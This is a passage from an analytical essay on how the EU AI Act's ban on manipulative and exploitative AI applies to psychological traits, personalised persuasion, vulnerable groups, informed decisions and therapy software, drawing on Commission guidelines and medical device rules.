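The final Act refers only to behaviour, but the Commission interprets it as also covering some effects on the mind. The Commission mentions the formation of values and opinions in its definition of subliminal techniques, and says that a technique can appreciably impair someone's decision-making by distorting how they form opinions and beliefs.

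For the Commission, it is enough that a system can trigger the behaviour and that significant harm is reasonably likely, whenever it might occur. It gives addiction-like behaviour as an example. The man's trade could therefore count even though it came a year after the videos, if the service used a prohibited technique and such losses were reasonably foreseeable.

The T1/T2 gap is therefore narrower than the paper suggests. Even the Parliament's draft did not require the harmful decision to follow immediately. The ban does not cover changes in preferences that are unlikely to lead to a harmful decision. Cases it does cover could still fail for lack of proof, because an authority would have to connect ten weeks of videos to a trade made much later. The Future of Privacy Forum also warns that the criterion of value- and opinion-formation is "highly subjective" and may be hard to apply.

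### From personality traits to psychological traits

The paper's other main proposal concerns the weaknesses that a system might exploit. Psychologists most often describe personality with the five-factor model, known as OCEAN after its initials:

- **Openness to experience:** inventive and curious, or consistent and cautious.
- **Conscientiousness:** efficient and organised, or extravagant and careless.
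- **Extraversion:** outgoing and energetic, or solitary and reserved.
- **Agreeableness:** friendly and compassionate, or critical and rational.
- **Neuroticism:** sensitive and nervous, or resilient and confident.

The HEXACO model adds a sixth factor, honesty-humility, which is supported by studies of personality words in different languages. Companies can estimate personality from online likes, phone use and taste in music. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman cite research finding that computer estimates are often more accurate than the judgements of close peers.

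Franklin, Tomei and Gorman considered recommending OCEAN to lawmakers, but it has many critics, and choosing either model would leave out other characteristics that a manipulator could use. They mention suggestibility (how readily someone accepts suggestions), hypnotisability, and nudgeability (how strongly the presentation of options affects a person's choices). A highly nudgeable customer might keep whichever insurance policy a website had preselected. They advise against a fixed list of traits because researchers will keep finding new ones.

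The paper proposes the term "psychological traits", defined as relatively stable psychological characteristics that are measured directly or inferred from data. According to a footnote, the traits in the passage on nudgeability are less stable than those discussed earlier and need more research, so some of the paper's examples may not meet its definition.

Stability matters because people are often easiest to exploit in a temporary state. Cohen describes a leaked 2017 document in which Facebook's Australian office told advertisers that it could detect when young users felt stressed, anxious or useless. Facebook denied targeting people on this basis. The paper's definition would not cover such passing feelings because they are not relatively stable characteristics.

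The definition of psychological traits in *Vague concepts in the EU AI Act will not protect citizens* drops the requirement that traits be stable and includes any property of a user's or group's psychology that someone measures or infers. It would therefore include even a liking for jazz. Almost every personalised service would then use psychological traits, and the law would have to rely on its other conditions to separate exploitation from ordinary service.

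### Whether personalised messages persuade better

The paper does not define "personalisation", but it describes two ways of tailoring influence. A system can infer a person's traits and choose a message to suit those traits, or it can learn from the person's past behaviour what they respond to. The two may be hard to tell apart in practice. A recommender might treat anxious people differently without calculating an anxiety score, and the paper does not explain whether such a system has "inferred" the trait.

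*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024) provided early evidence that language models can tailor messages to people's traits. Across seven sub-studies, ChatGPT wrote messages to suit characteristics such as Big Five traits, political orientation or moral values. The messages influenced attitudes and intentions in marketing, politics and health.

It is less certain how much the tailoring adds to the effect of a good general argument. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4. Some of these opponents received demographic information about the participant. When GPT-4 had this information, it was more persuasive than humans in 64.4% of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive. The odds that a participant would agree more after the debate were 81.2%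 higher than with a human opponent.

That result compares a personalised AI with humans, so it does not isolate the effect of personalisation. The comparison between GPT-4 with and without the information was originally significant, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports a calculation error. The corrected estimate is a 48.7% increase in the odds, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. The experiment was too small to tell whether personalisation helped a great deal or not at all.

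Hackenburg and colleagues, in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), note that demographic tailoring may give single political messages only a limited advantage, but may help more in longer conversations. Their experiment used messages of about 200 words from models that developers had probably not trained to persuade. Today's models are also much more capable than GPT-4. The evidence shows that AI can persuade people, but not yet that its effectiveness comes from knowing their psychological weaknesses.

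### Exploiting individuals and groups

Franklin and colleagues argue that exploiting an individual and exploiting a group call for different policies. Exploiting an individual means using an AI system to gain unduly from that person's weaknesses, which may be lasting or due to circumstances. The system first has to learn those weaknesses, often from intimate data, so they recommend strict data protection and informed consent.

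Exploiting a group means finding a measurable factor that strongly predicts its behaviour and then targeting that factor. The paper's example is loss avoidance, which a system could use to change how much risk people take. For groups, the paper recommends transparency and measures against bias.

Tiny effects on individuals can add up across a group. Suppose a tailored message raises the share of recipients who take out an expensive loan from 2.0% to 2.1%. Sending it to a million people would produce 1,000 extra loans, but nobody could tell which borrowers would otherwise have refused.

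The two kinds of exploitation are harder to separate than the paper's recommendations imply, because systems learn about individuals from groups. Cohen points out that a model trained on people who share their data can draw conclusions about similar people who don't, so someone who refuses consent may still be easy to target.

The paper also classes discrimination as a form of group exploitation, although a biased system can treat people unfairly without influencing any of their decisions. The Commission separates discrimination from exploitation more clearly. It does not automatically treat accidental bias against poor people as exploitation, but a provider that knows about unlawful discrimination and likely significant harm may be liable if it fails to act.

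Cohen mainly criticises the idea of vulnerable groups itself. In Cohen's view, the Commission assumed in its 2021 proposal that everyone outside the listed groups could look after themselves, which ignores differences within the groups and weaknesses among people outside them. Machine learning makes this omission serious because it can detect when a particular person is tired or anxious and adapt a message to them. The public also has little chance to discuss an advert that only one person sees, whereas it can discuss a shop's habit of charging €9.99 instead of €10.

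Cohen would therefore assume that anyone may be vulnerable, and restrict AI meant to change people's behaviour by using individual weaknesses inferred from their data. This is close to the paper's protection of psychological traits. But Cohen would leave out techniques based on general findings from behavioural science, which would exclude the paper's example of loss avoidance. The scope of Cohen's version would be easier to limit, since every shop window and website influences people somehow.

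### Who the final Act protects

In the final Act, legislators rejected both approaches and kept a list of groups in point (b), based on age, disability and specific social or economic situations. The Commission interprets "vulnerability" broadly, to include cognitive, emotional and physical weaknesses, but the weakness must result from belonging to one of these groups. Point (b) therefore does not cover an impulsive 35-year-old with a steady job, even if a betting app has accurately measured his impulsiveness.

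The Commission takes a "specific" situation to mean a legal status or membership of a vulnerable social or economic group, not a characteristic unique to one person. Extreme poverty and belonging to an ethnic or religious minority both count. Temporary unemployment, heavy debt and migration status may also count. Targeting people by their phone model or how often they travel generally does not count, even though both give some indication of income.

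People outside the listed groups have to rely on Article 5(1)(a). The Commission's examples of purposefully manipulative techniques include highly persuasive messages tailored to someone's personal data, if they cause significant harm. It also describes a system as manipulative if it secretly reads consumers' emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy, so point (a) can cover the exploitation of a passing mood.

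The Commission says authorities should normally assess how a technique would affect an average member of the targeted group. If that is difficult or ineffective because the manipulation is highly tailored, they may instead examine its effect on a specific individual.

A lonely person's protection still depends partly on whether they belong to one of the groups in point (b). Suppose a companion chatbot exploits three lonely users and makes them seriously ill. The first is 15, and point (b) would probably apply because the Commission considers children especially prone to becoming attached to AI. The second is 80, and point (b) might apply because the Commission says that manipulators may exploit the isolation of many older people. The third is a healthy 40-year-old with a good income. The Commission says that loneliness is not a specific socio-economic situation because anyone may experience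 it, so only point (a) could apply to him. The authority would then have to prove that the chatbot used a prohibited technique and impaired his ability to make an informed decision, which it would not have to prove for the teenager.

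## Informed decisions and the exemption for therapy

The lonely 40-year-old's case depends partly on what counts as an informed decision. The Act does not define the term, so Franklin and colleagues proposed a definition. They also wanted to narrow the Parliament's draft exemption for therapy, where patients may agree to otherwise illegal techniques.

### The paper's definition

For Franklin and colleagues, people make an informed decision if they have "full comprehension of the pertinent information, potential outcomes, and available alternatives" and no outside influence distorts their choice. They also need clear and accurate information about the AI system, including how it works, how it uses data and what risks it poses. The definition has four facets:

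1. **Full comprehension:** people understand the relevant information, the possible consequences and the alternatives.
2. **Accurate and sufficient information:** the information is complete and easy to understand, and nobody withholds or obscures anything crucial.
3. **Absence of subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques:** no covert or overt influence distorts perception, judgement or choice.
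4. **Understanding of AI influence:** people know how far the system could be influencing their choice and can allow for it.

Suppose a woman asks a bank's chatbot to help her choose between two loans. To meet this standard, she would have to understand the interest, the fees, the penalties for late payment and the alternatives, including not borrowing at all. Few borrowers understand all of this, whoever advises them. If the standard requires full comprehension, nearly all of them make uninformed decisions, and it cannot distinguish a manipulative chatbot from an honest leaflet. The fourth facet is even more demanding, because experiments on persuasion measure average effects across hundreds of people, so even the chatbot's developers could rarely tell one borrower how much it had changed her choice.

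The third facet also risks making the test circular, because an authority might identify manipulation by the impaired decision it leads to, and then identify an impaired decision by the presence of manipulation. *Vague concepts in the EU AI Act will not protect citizens* makes this worse by replacing "distorting external influences" with "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques" in the definition itself.

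The paper partly avoids this circularity because it defines a manipulative technique by incentive, intent and covertness, which an authority can examine without assessing anyone's decision. But the third facet of an informed decision then makes one of Article 5's conditions redundant. Once the authority has proved the technique, the decision is uninformed by definition, so the authority doesn't need to prove separately that the person's ability to decide was impaired. Software that covertly chooses maths exercises would fail this test even if its students ended up making better decisions.

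The wording of Article 5 could resolve both problems. The technique must *appreciably* impair an *ability*, and the person must take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. An authority therefore has to compare how people decide with and without the technique, which doesn't require anyone to decide perfectly in either case.

For example, researchers could give 1,000 borrowers a chatbot that falsely claims an offer will expire in five minutes, and another 1,000 the same chatbot without the claim. They could then ask everyone which loan costs less overall. If 60% answer correctly without the false deadline and only 35% with it, the deadline has impaired borrowers' ability to decide, even though 40% of those who never saw it were also wrong. The researchers wouldn't first have to agree on whether a false deadline is manipulation, so the test isn't circular.

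Such comparisons work best when the technique is easy to remove. A companion chatbot's affectionate tone may be present in every reply, and a version without it would be a different product. A comprehension test would also miss pressure that people understand but cannot resist. Someone may know what they will lose by spending another hour with the chatbot and still be unable to leave. The paper's third facet covers this case, though, because it includes overt influences.

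### The Commission's definition and consumer law

The European Commission's definition of an informed decision is less demanding. People need to know and understand the relevant information, including their options, the risks and benefits of each, and the AI system's possible effects on their behaviour. Other context may also matter. This resembles the paper's definition without the third facet or the word "full". The Commission cites no source for its definition. Doctors have long explained options, risks and benefits when they ask for consent, so both definitions may come from medical practice.

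The Commission describes appreciable impairment as a "substantially reduced ability to make informed and autonomous decisions", which fits the comparison above. But its approach is also circular, because it defines manipulative techniques as those that undermine autonomy. An authority would therefore examine the loss of autonomy twice, first to identify the technique and then to establish its effect. The paper's definition of manipulation has other faults, but it separates these two questions.

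The Commission draws on the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive to interpret material distortion, and Franklin and colleagues also cite the directive when they discuss informed decisions. The directive's average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and careful, which is a more realistic standard than full comprehension. The Court of Justice made it more realistic still in *Compass Banca* (2024), when it accepted that cognitive biases may impair an average consumer's decisions. The Court has also held that accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it in a way that distorts the consumer's decision.

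Authorities judge how a typical consumer would react to a practice, and do not have to prove that a certain percentage of consumers gave in to it. The Commission advises authorities to use behavioural research, so the loan experiment would be useful evidence, but the law would not require it.

The directive protects only consumers, and only in their dealings with businesses. Article 5 protects everyone and covers more kinds of harm, but the harm must be significant. Consumer law has no such threshold, so a false deadline that costs each borrower €20 could be illegal even though Article 5 does not apply.

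People can also make an informed decision to be influenced in ways they won't notice. The Commission gives the example of an AI system that uses subliminal techniques to help people learn a language faster. It does not consider this manipulative if the system operates transparently and users freely agree to it.

### The exemption in the Parliament's draft

Therapy raises the same question for people who may be ill or desperate. The Parliament's draft exempted AI systems intended for "approved therapeutical purposes" if the people exposed to them, or their legal guardians, gave specific informed consent. The exemption applied only to the ban on subliminal techniques.

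Franklin and colleagues accepted the reason for the therapy exemption, which is that manipulation or persuasion may be crucial to some psychiatric treatment. But they feared that a company could use subliminal techniques freely by mentioning a therapeutic purpose in its terms of service. They also worried about products with a second use, such as a mental health app that builds psychological profiles for targeting or a dermatology app that harvests biometric data.

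The fear about terms of service is somewhat exaggerated, because a sentence that most users never read would hardly count as specific informed consent. But the exemption did not specify who had to approve a therapeutic purpose, or on what evidence, and a company could have tried to exploit this.

The paper's broad definition of subliminal techniques would have widened the gap, because the exemption would have covered almost any influence that patients do not understand, including flattery that keeps them subscribed to an app.

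As a remedy, Franklin and colleagues proposed a licensing system for therapeutic AI. They also wanted "therapeutic purposes" to refer only to AI digital therapeutics regulated by the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Digital therapeutics are evidence-based software treatments for medical conditions, such as a course of cognitive behavioural therapy delivered through an app.

### Who regulates therapy software

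The EMA was the wrong regulator to name. It evaluates medicines, while software intended for treatment falls mainly under the Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in May 2021. Under that regulation, independent organisations called notified bodies assess riskier devices before companies can sell them. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) describes a much smaller role for the EMA, which since 2022 has provided the secretariat for expert panels on medical devices. The Commission now wants the EMA to also support national authorities, for instance when they disagree about how to classify a product, but the agency still would not license therapy apps.

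Read literally, the paper's definition would have excluded almost every stand-alone therapy app from the exemption. Franklin and colleagues acknowledged part of the problem. They called their definition insufficient and noted that the EMA had no harmonised procedure for digital therapeutics and that only Belgium and Germany had national frameworks for assessing them.

*The therapeutic caveat*, on OECD.AI, turns to the Medical Device Regulation instead. It proposes that companies submit a statement of intended purpose explaining how their system persuades or manipulates people and why the treatment depends on this. Companies might have to support the statement with evidence, and a public website could list the approved systems. An inspector could then compare the statement with what the system does. For example, if the stated purpose is to reduce panic attacks, messages that discourage users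 from cancelling their subscription would be hard to justify.

The medical device rules also discourage companies from falsely claiming that a product is therapy. A device's intended purpose depends on what its manufacturer writes on the label, in the instructions and in promotional material. A company that advertised its chatbot as a treatment for depression, hoping to benefit from the exemption, would therefore probably make it a medical device.

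Companies may do better by claiming less about what their software is for, because software meant only for "life-style and well-being purposes" is not a medical device, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI therapy under the EU AI Act* explains. It can be hard to tell the two kinds of software apart, because an app for managing depression and an app for general well-being may offer the same mood questionnaires, exercises and videos. Many people also seek emotional support from general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, whose makers did not design them to replace a therapist.

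### Rule 11 and the planned reform

How much outside checking a medical device receives depends on its risk class, which runs from I through IIa and IIb to III. Manufacturers generally certify class I devices themselves, while higher classes need a notified body. *The therapeutic caveat* warns that a company might claim the therapy exemption for a self-certified class I product without any independent check of whether it works, but considers this highly unlikely because of Rule 11, the regulation's rule for classifying software. *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR*, an overview of the planned reform by the law firm Gleiss Lutz, confirms that Rule 11 currently leaves virtually no medical software in class I.

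In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making class I the default for medical software. But software for critical situations, with a risk of death or irreversible deterioration, would go into class III, software for serious situations into class IIb, and software for non-serious situations into class IIa. COCIR, the trade association for medical imaging and health IT companies, argues in *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026) that these exceptions leave no room for class I. Gleiss Lutz has a similar concern. If they are right, most therapy apps that count as medical devices would still need a notified body.

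COCIR also points out that a product's class could depend on whether it "informs" or "drives" a patient's treatment, and that manufacturers can choose the word that suits them. The paper's worry about terms of service would then apply to another document. COCIR prefers to base the class on whether a health professional oversees the software's output. But its proposal would put software for non-serious conditions in class I even without such oversight, so a self-help app for mild anxiety might reach patients with no outside check.

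The reform is not yet law. Member states were still examining the proposal in June, according to the Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026). Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the Parliament is due to vote on it in December.

The result will also affect how much of the AI Act applies to these products. An AI medical device counts as high-risk under the Act only if it needs a third-party assessment. From 2 August 2028, providers of high-risk devices must manage risks, keep logs and allow for human oversight. The Commission wanted to remove most of these duties for medical devices, but the Parliament and the Council agreed in May 2026 to keep them, according to Gleiss Lutz. A therapy chatbot outside the high-risk category must still tell users that it is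 AI, and it may need to remind those who are distressed or becoming attached to it.

### Recital 29 and the stop-smoking chatbot

In the final Act, recital 29 replaces the exemption. Its official text, on the European Commission's *Recital 29* page, differs from the Parliament's version in several ways.

| | Parliament's draft | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Article 5 | Recital 29 |
| Scope | Subliminal techniques | Manipulative and exploitative practices |
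| Purpose | "Approved therapeutical purposes" | Lawful medical treatment that follows medical standards |
| Consent | Specific informed consent required | Explicit consent given as an example of what the law and medical standards require |

The new wording addresses much of the paper's concern. A company cannot meet medical standards by adding a sentence to its terms of service, and a recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot create an exception by itself. But the recital covers more techniques than the draft exemption did, and neither it nor the Act created the licensing system that Franklin and colleagues wanted. The Commission's example is the use of subliminal techniques in psychological treatment or physical rehabilitation, with explicit consent as a condition.

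Another of its examples shows that a company may not need the recital. A therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to steer people towards a healthier lifestyle and help them give up habits such as smoking. The technique is of a prohibited kind and may well change behaviour substantially, since some users quit who otherwise would not have. The Commission still considers the chatbot lawful because significant harm is unlikely. Quitting may cause temporary discomfort and stress, but the long-term health benefits outweigh them.

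The Commission does not mention a doctor, a clinical trial or the user's consent in this example. This seems inconsistent with its language-learning example, where transparency and consent were decisive. Suppose a man who enjoys smoking asks the chatbot for advice about his diet and gives up cigarettes because of sounds he never consciously heard. He would be healthier, but he would not have made an informed decision to stop.

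Calling a product therapeutic does not exempt it from the prohibition if it causes serious harm. The Commission would prohibit a well-being chatbot that exploits users' vulnerabilities and leads some of them to exercise without rest or water until they have a heart attack. It would also prohibit a mental health chatbot that exploits people's intellectual disabilities to sell them expensive medical products. In the smoking example, the Commission assumes that the chatbot aims to promote healthy habits and has no hidden aim.

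Franklin and colleagues were worried that nobody would check such assumptions. For example, a stop-smoking chatbot that doesn't work might covertly persuade people to keep paying €10 a month and to do without the nicotine patches their doctor would have recommended. The fee is probably too small to count as significant harm. Continued smoking is serious, but an authority would have to show that the chatbot made it more likely. Before the chatbot went on sale, a notified body could ask for evidence that it works, but only if the company presented it as a treatment for nicotine dependence and not as a guide to healthier living.
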